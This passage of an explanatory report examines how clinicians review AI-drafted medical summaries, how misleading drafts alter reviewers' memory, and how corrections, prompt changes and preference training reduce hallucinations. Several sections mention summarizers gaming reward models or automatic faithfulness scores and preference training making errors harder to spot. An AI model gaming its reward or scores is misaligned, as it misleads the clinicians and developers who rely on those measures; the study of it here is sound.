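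If the participants had been reviewing the misleading summaries, at most 44.8% could have noticed the wrong sign by comparing the text with what they remembered. The real share would probably have been lower, because some correct answers must have been guesses.

Some participants may never have noticed the sign and just believed what they read, so this doesn't prove that the summaries erased anyone's memory. The accurate summaries also gave participants the right answer shortly before the test, so 83.6% probably overstates how many would have remembered the sign without help. Whether the draft replaces a memory or fills a gap makes little difference for a reviewer, because the wrong detail feels right in both cases and the error stays in.

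There are better reasons to doubt that the effect is as strong in a hospital. A doctor usually knows a patient much better than a volunteer knows a 25-second video, and someone who has to correct a summary will probably read it more critically than someone who only has to read it. The researchers themselves also inserted the wrong sign into the summaries, so the experiment measures an error's effect on memory, not how often AI makes that error. They separately asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to summarize the videos, and 19 of the 20 summaries failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. But the experiment tested only wrong details, so it is unclear whether people also forget what a summary leaves out.

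The timing of sign-off may make matters worse. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a 1978 study in which the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed people slides of a car accident. They found that misleading information had a larger effect when people received it just before the memory test than when they received it immediately after the slides. A doctor who reads a discharge summary at the end of a long stay and approves it on the spot is in much the same position as the people who received the information just before the test.

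The problem also arises outside medicine. Police increasingly use AI to write incident reports, according to Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*. An officer might check such a report against memory, come to remember a mistake in it as fact and later repeat it in court. The report and the testimony would then appear to confirm each other, although the mistake in both came from the AI's draft.

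Opening the record prevents most of this if the record contains the answer. The doctor's memory is the only check on anything that nobody wrote down. Recalling the main events before reading the draft probably helps, although Sim, Eiger and Kohno's results don't show whether it would.

### How much the missed errors matter

Defenders of ordinary sign-off can accept these figures and still think the system works well enough. The pediatric researchers checked the 117 final records meant for doctors and found no discrepancies that they rated as seriously consequential. If the 20 remaining errors did so little harm, perhaps the clinicians were right to spend their time on other things.

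The result is reassuring, but it can't rule out rare serious errors. Only 58 of the records began as AI drafts, and finding no serious errors in 58 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, or about three a day in an emergency department that discharges 50 children daily. The real rate is probably much lower, but confirming that would take a far larger study. The trial also didn't track the children's long-term health.

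Selective checking can also be rational. The value of checking a statement depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm the error would do. Suppose that one drug dose in 200 is wrong, one social history in ten is badly worded, and a wrong dose does 100 times as much harm as a badly worded social history. A minute of checking doses then prevents five times as much harm as a minute of checking social histories. A doctor with three minutes should start with the doses, and may never get to the social history.

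This only works if reviewers know where the errors are and which ones matter. The clinicians in the pediatric trial corrected most of the additions but few of the wrong expansions, although the drafts contained equal numbers of each. If they deliberately skipped the abbreviations because they expected the model to get them right, they were mistaken. Wrong expansions can also be harmful because they hide the original ambiguity. A doctor who reads "MS" in a note knows they have to work out what it means, but has no reason to question "multiple sclerosis".

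Another reply is that doctors also make mistakes when they write without AI. In Seoul, the notes that physicians wrote without the AI scored lower for correctness than the edited drafts. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, a study of 100 hospital stays, blinded reviewers checked AI-written and physician-written summaries for inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations. They rated the overall quality almost the same, at 3.67 out of 5 for the AI's summaries and 3.77 for the physicians'. The AI's summaries contained more errors, mostly omissions, but the potential for harm was low.

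The physicians in that study sometimes wrote things that the notes didn't support. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: LLM-Produced Discharge Summaries Comparable to MD-Produced Ones* quotes two possible explanations from the researchers. The physicians may have had new information that nobody had yet written down, or they may have misremembered what happened during the stay.

The fair comparison is therefore between a reviewed AI draft and what the doctor would have written instead, and the evidence is mixed. At NYU Langone, the edited AI summaries contained more made-up content than the doctor-written ones but were also more complete, and attending physicians rated the two about equally overall. The figures from the pediatric trial don't include a count of minor errors in the conventional documents, so we can't tell whether 20 errors in 58 documents is better or worse than usual.

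If AI drafts turn out to be no worse than doctors' own notes, that is a good argument for using them, but not for treating the signature as proof of accuracy. A hospital that wants to know what its reviewers miss has to compare a sample of drafts with the signed versions and the records, and count each kind of error separately. In the pediatric trial, 58 documents were enough to reveal the problem with abbreviations. The remedy may not involve the reviewers. If the developers could get the model to leave abbreviations unchanged, all 22 wrong expansions would disappear, and clinicians reviewing just as carefully as before would leave 4 errors instead of 20.

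## The case for sending corrections back: revising summaries and prompts in rounds

When a doctor changes "right wrist" to "left wrist" and signs the summary, the correction helps one patient. The software is just as likely to make the same mistake tomorrow, and somebody will have to catch it again. Advocates of feedback loops think this wastes most of the reviewer's effort. Finding an error and working out why it is wrong usually takes longer than fixing it, and a hospital that keeps only the corrected text loses that work.

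Suppose a hospital's software writes 1,000 summaries a month, and 50 of them mention a follow-up appointment that nobody arranged. Reviewers who catch 80% of these errors leave 10 in the records every month. If a developer adds an instruction to the prompt that prevents 90% of the errors, the drafts contain five, and the same reviewers leave one.

Feedback should help most with mistakes that recur, such as the wrongly expanded abbreviations in the pediatric trial. If a model often invents appointments, an instruction forbidding this may stop it. An error that appears once in several thousand summaries, such as confusing left and right, is harder to fix this way because there is no pattern for an instruction to address.

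### Correcting one summary

Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022) developed a detailed version of the loop for single summaries in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*. They built a dataset called DeFacto from one-sentence news summaries written by PEGASUS, a summarization model that predates ChatGPT. Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test compared each summary with the original article.

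In one article, the BBC denied having faked a chase between an iguana and some snakes in a nature program. The summary reported the denial correctly but named the program as *Planet Earth II*, a title that doesn't appear in the article. The full loop for this summary would run as follows:

1. **Find the error.** The worker reads the article and decides that it doesn't support everything in the summary.
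2. **Classify it.** The title is an addition, so the error is extrinsic.
3. **Explain it.** The worker writes that the source text doesn't mention *Planet Earth II*.
4. **Point to evidence.** The worker selects a sentence from the article, in this case the BBC's denial, which describes the scene without naming the program.
5. **Write an instruction.** The worker fills in one of six templates (remove, add, replace, modify, rewrite or other). Here the instruction is to remove the information about *Planet Earth II*.
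6. **Revise.** The model makes the smallest edit that carries out the instruction.
7. **Check again.** A reviewer compares the new version with the article, in case the error is still there or the edit has caused another.

In DeFacto, the workers also edited the summaries themselves, so the researchers could compare human edits with the model's. The workers usually removed extrinsic errors and replaced intrinsic ones with the correct information.

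The iguana scene did appear in *Planet Earth II*, so removing the title made the summary more faithful to its source but less informative. A news editor might well have kept the title, but in a medical record it is safer to remove any detail the source doesn't support.

Deleting a title by hand is usually quicker than explaining to a model why it should go. Liu and colleagues paid $1.20 to $2.00 per one-sentence summary at a rate of $12 an hour, which implies six to ten minutes each. A reviewer who only wants one correct summary is usually better off typing the fix. Sending corrections back to the model makes more sense when a mistake affects several parts of a long document, or when somebody will use the explanation again.

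### How much the feedback helped

Of the 2,561 annotated summaries in DeFacto, 71.1% had at least one error. Extrinsic errors appeared in 58.8% and intrinsic errors in 22.0%, and some summaries had both. These rates are weak evidence about current models, because PEGASUS was trained on a news collection in which, by one estimate, about 77% of the example summaries contained unsupported material.

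Liu and colleagues then trained a separate model to edit faulty summaries, using 701 of the workers' corrections. They tested it on other faulty summaries and varied the feedback it received. DAE is an automatic score for faithfulness, from 0 to 1. The last column shows the word overlap between the model's edit and the human edit, from 0 to 100.

| Version of the summary | DAE score | Overlap with human edit |
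|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 0.704 | 76.0 |
| Model edit, no feedback on this summary | 0.835 | 77.0 |
| Model edit, with explanation | 0.899 | 81.8 |
| Model edit, with instructions | 0.904 | 88.7 |
| Model edit, with both | 0.911 | 89.2 |
| Human edit | 0.905 | 100 |

With both kinds of feedback, the model scored slightly higher than the people who had written the feedback. But nearly two thirds of the improvement over the draft (0.131 of 0.207) came without any feedback on the summary being edited. The editing model had learned from the 701 earlier corrections, and the fact that they helped with other summaries supports the claim that corrections are worth reusing.

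The researchers also tried having a second model write the instructions instead of a person. Human raters judged 39% of its instructions useful and another 31% partly useful. When the editing model followed them, its score rose from 0.835 to 0.859, about a third of the gain from human instructions. Models of that period seem to have been worse at working out what was wrong than at making the change.

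### Why the score is weak evidence

DAE stands for dependency arc entailment. The software breaks a summary into grammatical links between words, such as the link between "right" and "wrist", and a trained classifier predicts whether the source supports each link. The score is then

DAE = supported links ÷ all links

The classifier makes mistakes. Human editors had corrected every summary in the bottom row of the table, yet those summaries scored only 0.905. Some may still have contained errors, but the classifier probably also marked down accurate text. The measurement is too rough for a difference of 0.006 between the model and the human editors to mean much.

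A summary's score can also rise without its errors being corrected. Suppose a summary has 20 links and two are wrong, for a score of 0.90. Deleting the two wrong links raises the score to 1, even if the summary needed the correct information in their place. Adding an irrelevant but accurate sentence with 20 more links instead raises the score to 0.95 and leaves both errors in place. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) reports that adding random sentences from the source to inaccurate summaries often raised their automatic scores at least as much as real corrections did.

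In *Reference Matters*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested whether correcting a summary changes its DAE score. College students corrected summaries of everyday conversations, and the researchers scored each faulty summary before and after. DAE gave both versions the same score 97% of the time in one collection and 93% in another. It did much better on DeFacto's news summaries, where human editing raised the average score considerably. But a hospital couldn't assume that it would work on medical notes.

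Liu and colleagues' human evaluation is better evidence. Three raters judged each of 100 summaries that the model had edited when given the article and instructions. By majority vote, 97% were more consistent with the article than the original summary, and 91% followed the instructions. However, a summary can be more consistent than a bad draft and still contain an error, so the 97% doesn't measure how many were correct.

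### What newer models can do

The researchers had to train an editor because the general-purpose models of the time were poor at making small changes. GPT-3.5, given the same instructions without special training, had a DAE score of 0.910, but its versions were less similar to the human edits than the unedited drafts were (72.2 against 76.0). It tended to rewrite the sentence when it only needed to change a few words. This is a serious fault in a review loop because the reviewer then has to check the whole text again.

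Developers can now ask a general-purpose model to make a small edit. The system in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) first has a model write a one-sentence diagnosis of each flagged claim and the correct content to replace it. It then prompts the model to change only the flagged words. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) similarly highlights unsupported passages in medical summaries and asks the model to revise them. In both systems, software finds the errors, but a reviewer's comments could be used instead.

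One benchmark suggests that models have become much better at editing documents. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) asked 19 models to make a complicated change to a document and then, in a separate session, to undo it. A model that restored the original perfectly would score 100. GPT-4o scored 45.6, GPT-5.4 scored 94.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8. The tasks included splitting a set of accounts into separate files and merging them again, so a one-word correction to a short summary should be much easier.

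### Correcting the prompt

Developers can also use corrections without retraining the model, by improving the prompt (the written instructions the model receives with every document). A change to the prompt affects every later summary, so it can make better use of the reviewer's time but also carries more risk.

Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues developed their prompts by having clinicians check the results of each change. They used GPT-4 to write notes from 25 transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors, and repeated this in 18 configurations. Two doctors compared every sentence of a note with the transcript and looked for anything relevant that was missing from the note. They marked an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and wrote down their reasons. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The team then changed the prompt or the workflow and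 had doctors check the new notes.

The doctors' written reasons are useful because developers can turn them into rules. In the preprint by Asgari and colleagues, one reviewer objected to the phrase "possibly stress related" in a note about chest pain because the physician hadn't said it. Another pointed out that a note should have recorded that the patient had no allergies. A later prompt required every note to state whether the patient had drug allergies. That rule would have helped with the missing penicillin allergy in the injured-wrist example.

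The overall hallucination rate of 1.47% is a share of the sentences in the notes, while the omission rate of 3.45% is a share of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, so comparing the two rates understates how much more common omissions were. The doctors found 1,712 omissions and 191 hallucinations, or about nine to one. Hallucinations were more often major, but major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84.

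The averages also hide large differences between configurations. These are the total counts for 25 notes before and after three of the changes:

| Change | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More specific template and style rules | 9 → 8 | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| Extracting a list of facts before writing the note | 9 → 54 | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |
| Three rounds of changes to a prompt for structured records | 4 → 3 | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |

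In their first revision, Asgari and colleagues told the model to include important negative findings, preserve quantities and write "unknown" when the status of a medical problem was missing. They also dropped a warning that every decision was a matter of life or death. Major hallucinations fell from four to one, but minor ones rose from five to seven. The fall in major hallucinations could easily be luck. If the two prompts were equally good, five major hallucinations would still split at least this unevenly about three times in eight. Omissions also fell, and that drop is much more convincing. The team aimed to change one thing at a time, but this revision combined several changes, so it isn't clear which of them helped.

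The second change, asking the model to list the facts before writing the note, produced six times as many hallucinations. Perhaps the model lost the context of each fact, or carried mistakes from the list into the note. The change had seemed likely to improve accuracy, so the result is a good argument for testing. This configuration produced 28% of all the hallucinations in the study. If its notes were of average length, about 7.5% of their sentences contained a hallucination, compared with about 0.4% for the best of the structured prompts. The overall rate of 1.47% therefore doesn't describe any single system that a clinic might use.

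The third set of changes added similar style rules and an instruction to focus on the patient's main complaints, and it restricted the headings the model could use. The fall from 61 major omissions to none is too large to be due to chance.

There are still reasons to be cautious about these results. The main comparisons used the same 25 consultations, so some rules may work less well on new consultations. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product they were improving, and the reporting checklist *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* lists their hallucination rate as the lowest in a published range that extends to 61.6%. GPT-4 is also old now, and a prompt that corrects one model's weaknesses may be unnecessary or harmful for another.

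### Organizing the experts

Feedback is only useful if reviewers agree on what counts as an error. If one doctor tags a simplified definition as a mistake and another leaves it alone, a developer can't tell what to change.

Salvi, Chawla and colleagues (2025), in *PERCS*, asked two practicing physicians to review 2,000 summaries of medical research. GPT-4 had written four summaries of each of 500 abstracts, one each for laypeople, pre-medical students, researchers in other fields and medical experts. The physicians first practiced on 32 summaries in two rounds and met to reconcile how they interpreted the error labels. They then labeled another 40 summaries, with almost complete agreement, before going on to the full set.

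For each summary, the physicians read the abstract, then highlighted any faulty passage in the summary, labeled it and proposed a correction. The labels covered 11 types of error, including wrong definitions, wrong numbers, contradictions, omissions, overstated conclusions and language unsuited to the reader. Identifying some errors required medical knowledge. For example, an abstract may not explain what insulin does, so a physician has to judge whether an explanation added to the summary is right.

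The guidelines reserved "hallucination" for content that neither the abstract nor general medical knowledge supports. Under that rule, the comment that warfarin slows clotting would be acceptable. A hospital that sends corrections back needs to settle such questions first, or one reviewer may tell the model to add helpful explanations while another tells it to remove them.

Readers later rated the corrected summaries for faithfulness, with averages from 4.34 to 5 out of 5 across the four audiences. They didn't rate the uncorrected drafts, so the ratings don't show how much the physicians' corrections improved the summaries.

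Salvi and colleagues also put three of the corrected summaries into the prompt as examples for other models to imitate, which generally gave the best balance of coverage, readability and faithfulness. The effect on faithfulness alone was small. For lay summaries, three of the four models they tested improved slightly on an automatic faithfulness score and one got slightly worse. But examples are easy to reuse, and nobody has to turn a correction into a general rule.

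### When to stop

The simplest rule for a single summary is to stop revising when the reviewer or checking software finds no more errors, or after a fixed number of rounds. The clinical system in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization* follows it. Most loops are short. The news system usually finished in one or two rounds, and the system for answering heart-medicine questions in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) averaged 1.30 rounds.

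A text can still be wrong when the checker has no more objections. The checker may have missed an error, or the model may have made a claim too vague to challenge. Revision can also introduce errors. In the heart-medicine system, an audit of the claims the checker had challenged found 49 errors in the final answers, 17 of which (35%) came from corrections. In 15 cases, the checker had rejected a correct claim and the model had replaced it with a wrong one. That system answered questions, and software checked the answers, so the rates may not apply to doctors reviewing summaries. But a doctor who misreads the record can also introduce errors, because a model that follows instructions well will make a wrong correction if told to.

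The residual-error formula also applies to each round of revision. Suppose each round fixes 60% of the errors and introduces one. A draft with 10 errors has 5 after the first round, 3 after the second and 2.2 after the third. Further rounds achieve little, since the number levels off at about 1.7. A draft that starts with one error gets worse, with 1.4 after the first round. Real revision loops should do better on good drafts if they change only what someone has flagged. A general request to "check this again and improve it" is riskier.

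Small losses can also accumulate. In Laban and colleagues' test, even the best three models had damaged about a quarter of the content on average after 20 edits. Few people would revise a summary 20 times, but software that updates a hospital record every day could. Writing each new version from the original notes is safer than working from yesterday's summary.

Another round is most likely to help when it brings in new information. The review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about revision in general, and recommends counting the errors a revision fixes separately from those it causes. A doctor who remembers the patient, or who has found the right page of the record, can give the model information it missed. A model that critiques its own draft often adds little new information. When Salvi and colleagues had four models do this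 for lay summaries, the automatic faithfulness score fell for all four. Such scores are unreliable, as DAE shows, but they showed no sign of a large benefit.

A prompt needs a different test, because developers can keep improving it on the same documents long after it has stopped getting better on new ones. They should try each promising version on a large enough set of cases that they didn't use while writing it. Asgari and colleagues' best structured prompt produced no major omissions in 25 notes, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 14%. The team would have to check several hundred new notes to show that it was below 1%, and repeat at least part of that work whenever the underlying model changed.

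## Training the summarizer on human judgements

Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how likely it is to write each word, whereas a better prompt changes only its instructions. People can guide this training by choosing the better of two summaries, marking the faulty sentences in a summary, or correcting the summary. Choosing between summaries is the oldest of these methods, but a choice contains little information about hallucinations.

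### From a choice to a reward

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, developed the standard version of this method at OpenAI. They showed paid labelers Reddit posts, each with two summaries, and asked which summary was better, collecting 64,832 comparisons. They then trained a *reward model*, a second language model that scores a summary of a given post. Finally, they had the summarizer write new summaries and adjusted its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely.

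The reward model learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the labelers' choices:

loss = −log σ(score of preferred summary − score of other summary)

The function σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) turns the difference between the scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first summary. Suppose two summaries of the wrist record differ in one word, "left" or "right", and the labeler correctly chooses "left". If the reward model gives "left" a score of 0.4 and "right" 1.2, the difference is −0.8, so the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is 0.31 and the loss is 1.17. Training raises the score for "left" and lowers the score for "right". Once the two scores have swapped, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37.

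The summarizer's own reward includes a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as:

reward = score − β × log(new probability of the summary ÷ original probability)

Suppose β is 0.1, and the new model is 20 times as likely as the original to write a summary that scores 1.2. The penalty is 0.3, so the reward is 0.9. A summary that scores 1.5 but has become 1,000 times as likely gets a reward of only 0.81. Without the penalty, the summarizer could start producing odd text that the reward model scores too highly. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened the penalty, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

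Many newer projects use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It replaces each score in the first formula with β × log(new probability ÷ original probability). Training then makes the preferred summary more likely and the other less likely.

In the 2020 results, labelers preferred the summaries of a small model trained on feedback to the ones Reddit users had written 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Labelers also rated the models trained on feedback higher than the imitators on accuracy, meaning how well the post supported the summary, but the biggest gain was in how much of the post the summaries covered.

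### Why preferences are a poor guide to hallucination

In the wrist example, the two summaries differed only in the error. Real pairs also differ in length, style and choice of detail, and the labeler gives one verdict on all these differences together. A labeler may prefer a summary because it reads well and mentions the follow-up appointment, without noticing that it also mentions ibuprofen, which was invented. Training on that preference makes the reward model slightly more likely to favor summaries with the invented ibuprofen.

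Whether these effects cancel out depends on how often labelers notice invented details. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, one summary is clean and the other has an invented detail that makes it look more complete. Labelers who notice the invention always choose the clean summary, and those who don't notice choose it only 30% of the time. If they notice half of the inventions, the clean summary wins 50 + 15 = 65 times. If they notice a fifth, it wins only 20 + 24 = 44 times, and training will favor the inventions. The two summaries win equally often when labelers notice about 29% of the inventions. Detection rates can fall below that, as in the pediatric trial, where clinicians corrected only 27% of the wrongly expanded abbreviations.

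A reward model trained on human judgements can be biased toward longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small improvements to summaries, then tested whether the reward model preferred the improved versions. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the larger reward model preferred it 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Removing a hallucination usually makes a summary shorter, so this bias works against such edits. The model could still detect some errors. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it preferred the correct version 97.2% of the time.

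Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested what influences people's overall ratings of a text. They collected 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowd workers marked the errors in each text, and another group rated its quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the ratings most, while unfaithful and false statements lowered them much less.

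In a second experiment, they told models to write either cautiously or assertively, without telling the crowd workers. The researchers then checked 300 of the 1,500 outputs carefully themselves, to estimate how many errors there really were. These are the percentages of outputs in which each group found an error, leaving out refusals:

| Style | Unfaithful: crowd workers | Unfaithful: researchers | False: crowd workers | False: researchers |
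|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5 | 14.6 | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction | 5.0 | 15.2 | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.6 | 19.3 | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive texts, where the crowd workers found the fewest. The crowd workers flagged unfaithful statements at 58% of the researchers' rate in cautious texts but only 13% in assertive ones. These aren't exact detection rates, because some of the crowd workers' flags may have been false alarms. The researchers also checked only about 60 texts in each style, so each of their percentages is based on just 6 to 14 errors. Still, the crowd workers' figures fall by two thirds from cautious to assertive texts while the researchers' figures rise, which is hard to explain without some effect of tone.

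The crowd workers' pay gave them little reason to check more carefully. They earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, at a typical rate of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair.

Quality ratings also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). If people prefer assertive text and miss more of its errors, preference training could produce a model whose hallucinations are harder to catch. This would add to the automation bias that reviewers already have to resist. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which had preference training, was more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. This is weak evidence that the training made it more assertive, since the models differed in many other ways.

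### Marking the error itself

An obvious improvement is to ask people where the error is. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* for a model that answers questions from a set of passages. The task isn't summarization, but one of their error types, a statement that the passages contradict or don't support, is a hallucination in the sense used here.

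Crowd workers highlighted each faulty stretch of text and labeled it as irrelevant or repetitive, or as incorrect or unverifiable. They also noted any missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of the three problems. The reward model for factual errors gave +1 or −1 after every sentence, and the researchers multiplied this reward by a weight of 0.5.

On a strict reading, this reward would score three sentences of the injured-wrist summary at −0.5 each (those with the right wrist, the comment on warfarin and the ibuprofen) and the other two at +0.5 each. An ordinary preference reward would give the whole summary one number at the end, and the model would have to learn from many examples which sentences had lowered it.

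Marking errors took the crowd workers about six minutes per question, the same as comparing answers. The error labels were also easier for reward models to learn. The reward model for missing information matched people's judgments of which of two answers was more complete 70.9% of the time. The one trained on overall preferences matched people's choices only 57.2% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

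People then marked the errors in 200 test answers from each model. Preference training had greatly reduced factual errors compared with the starting model, so even a poor signal can help. Training on marked errors reduced them further but improved overall quality only slightly. People preferred the answer from the model trained on marked errors in 30.5% of cases and the preference-trained model's answer in 24.5%, and called the rest a tie.

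Separate rewards can also conflict. When Wu and colleagues removed the reward for relevance, the answers became about three quarters longer because the model copied large parts of the source passages. Copying is a safe way to be faithful, but it defeats the purpose of a summary. When they removed the factual reward instead, the model tended to answer without using the passages and hallucinated a lot.

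### Learning from clinicians' edits

Even six minutes per text is a lot to ask of a doctor, but doctors who correct drafts already show where the errors are, without extra work. Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, trained a model on corrections that clinicians and scribes had made to AI notes in their normal work. The training set had only 70 notes, from seven physicians.

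Their software lines up the draft with the edited version and sorts the words into those the editor kept, deleted or added. In one of their illustrations, the draft "patient takes one aspirin daily" becomes "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". If *p* is the probability that the model gives a word at that point in the text, training treats the words like this:

| Words | Goal of training | Loss |
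|---|---|---|
| Kept: patient, aspirin | Keep them likely | −log *p* |
| Deleted: takes, one, daily | Make them less likely | −log(1 − *p*) |
| Added: doesn't, want, to, take | Make them more likely | −log *p* |

If the model assigns "daily" a probability of 0.8, the loss for that word is 1.61, and it falls to 0.11 when the probability falls to 0.1. If the model assigns "doesn't" a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.00, and it falls to 0.69 when the probability rises to 0.5.

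DPO is less suited to this kind of data. Clinicians changed only about 6% of the words on average, but DPO treats the whole draft as the rejected summary. It therefore penalizes most of the words it rewards in the edited version. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024), a later project on clinical summaries, makes the same objection and favors word-by-word training for small edits.

The method assumes that the words clinicians delete are wrong and the words they add are ones the model should have written. But doctors often delete accurate phrases they find clumsy and add things the model had no way of knowing. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analyzed 30,000 notes that software had drafted from recorded visits and clinicians had edited. They estimate that more than 45% contained at least one edit that the model's input didn't support.

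Suppose the woman with the injured wrist mentions on her way out that she has stopped taking warfarin, and her doctor corrects the summary. The correction helps the patient, but a model trained on it is given a record that lists warfarin and a "correct" summary that says she has stopped taking it. The model has no access to the conversation, so it learns to write plausible things that aren't in the record. The edits in which a reviewer's own knowledge matters most are therefore the most dangerous ones to train on.

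When Jeong and colleagues trained models on unfiltered edits, the summaries became more like the ones clinicians write but contained more unsupported content. When they first used software to undo unsupported edits and those reflecting personal taste, the models kept much of the improvement and stayed largely faithful. Real edits are confidential, so GPT-5.5 simulated them for these experiments, using records from 5,821 hospital stays. Nurse practitioners checked a sample of 25 edits and found all of them reasonable, but simulated edits are probably tidier than a busy doctor's.

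A hospital that wants to learn from its reviewers' corrections should store the exact input given to the model along with each draft and final version. Otherwise, nobody can tell later which edits the record supported.

### Replacing the labeler with a detector

Software can also choose the better summary. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* paired each original draft with a version revised by its detector-guided system, then used DPO to train the model to prefer the revision. This required no human labeling, and the trained model wrote new summaries without the detector or extra rounds of revision.

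The task was to turn doctors' accounts of hospital stays into summaries for patients. Clinicians who didn't know which model had written a summary counted its hallucinations. Two of them checked each summary, and they resolved their disagreements. These are the totals for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model:

| Version | Unsupported additions | Contradictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21 | 8 | 29 |
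| Trained to imitate clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Original model, with detector-guided revision | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Detector-guided preference training | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Training on what clinicians had written nearly doubled the hallucinations, probably because, as Jeong and colleagues say, clinicians draw on more than the text given to the model. Detector-guided training cut hallucinations by 48%. The clinicians' ratings for relevance also rose, from 3.23 to 3.90 out of 5, so the model doesn't seem to have reduced hallucinations just by leaving things out.

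A gap as large as 29 to 15 would still occur about one time in 20 if the two models were equally good and their errors were independent. The 15 also comes from the best-performing variant, and reporting the best variant tends to overstate how well a method works. By one clinician's count, Gemma 3 4B, another small model, made 15 hallucinations before any such training and 13 after it. The method may mainly help models that start with many unsupported additions.

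All of the improvement was in additions. MedCAT, the detector used in training, matches medical terms in the summary with terms in the source. It can flag a drug that the source never mentions, but it could easily miss "right wrist" where the source has "left wrist". That may not fully explain the result, because revising drafts with the same detector left only one contradiction. Whatever the cause, reviewers may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. If they caught 82% of additions and 27% of contradictions, the rates at which clinicians in the pediatric trial corrected additions and wrong expansions, they would leave about 9.6 of the original model's 29 errors and 7.1 of the trained model's 15. Training would then halve the errors in the drafts but reduce the errors left after review by only about a quarter.

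### Which gains people confirmed

The clinicians' count is unusual because much of the research on training for faithfulness relies on automatic scores, which can rise even when accuracy doesn't improve. Yao and colleagues mostly measured how closely the new notes matched the edited ones in wording and medical terms. Two medical students also ranked the outputs for 25 examples, and their ranking agreed with GPT-4's. But the examples came from a different collection, for privacy reasons, and the students ranked the outputs rather than counting hallucinations. The study shows that a model can learn to write more like its editors, but this doesn't necessarily make its summaries more faithful.

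Two projects from 2026 go further and leave people out of both the training signal and the main tests:

- Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, planted errors in good summaries and trained models to prefer the originals. An automatic faithfulness score rose from 0.72 to 0.77 for their smallest model, but only from 0.95 to 0.96 for the largest, which did just as well when it simply imitated good summaries.
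- Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, had two automatic scores compare pairs of similar summaries and kept only the pairs on which the scores agreed. They report consistent gains, according to other automatic scores and ChatGPT.

Ye and colleagues were right to test with different scores from the ones they trained on. A model can learn to exploit the weaknesses of whatever scores it, so doing well on the scores used in training is weak evidence of improvement. For example, the share of sentences approved by Wu and colleagues' factual reward model rose from 74.9% before training to 81.6% after, but the 200 answers that people checked are much better evidence that errors fell.

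Combining several qualities into one score can also hide a loss of faithfulness. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a paper on medical reasoning, training that rewarded only correct answers raised a combined score from 3.42 to 3.65. Correctness, relevance and consistency improved, but the score for factual support fell by 0.43.

People have confirmed gains in the faithfulness of summaries only through the accuracy ratings from 2020 and the clinicians' count of hallucinations in a few small models. These results show that training can help, but not how much it would help a hospital that already uses a much stronger model.

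Detectors don't remove the need for human judgment either. *HARPO* (2026) trained its detector on passages that people had marked as hallucinated, and tested it on more passages marked the same way. People also need to check a detector on the kind of text it will judge, and its rate of agreement with them can be misleading. In *ReLay* (2026), a study of medical summaries for lay readers, an AI judge of faithfulness agreed with the majority of three medical annotators on 70 of 77 claims (90.9%), about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. But if only seven of the claims had been unsupported, a judge that approved every claim would have scored the same. A developer who plans to train on a detector's verdicts needs to know what share of the real hallucinations it catches, which requires people to check summaries against their sources.

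## The case for letting software look first

Software that detects hallucinations can also support the reviewer. In *assisted review*, it points out possible errors or finds the relevant part of the record, and a person still judges the whole summary. In *triage*, it checks every statement, and people review only the doubtful ones. Assisted review is meant to raise the reviewer's detection rate. Triage saves much more reading, but if the software passes an error with high confidence, no person reviews it.

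### Suggesting possible faults

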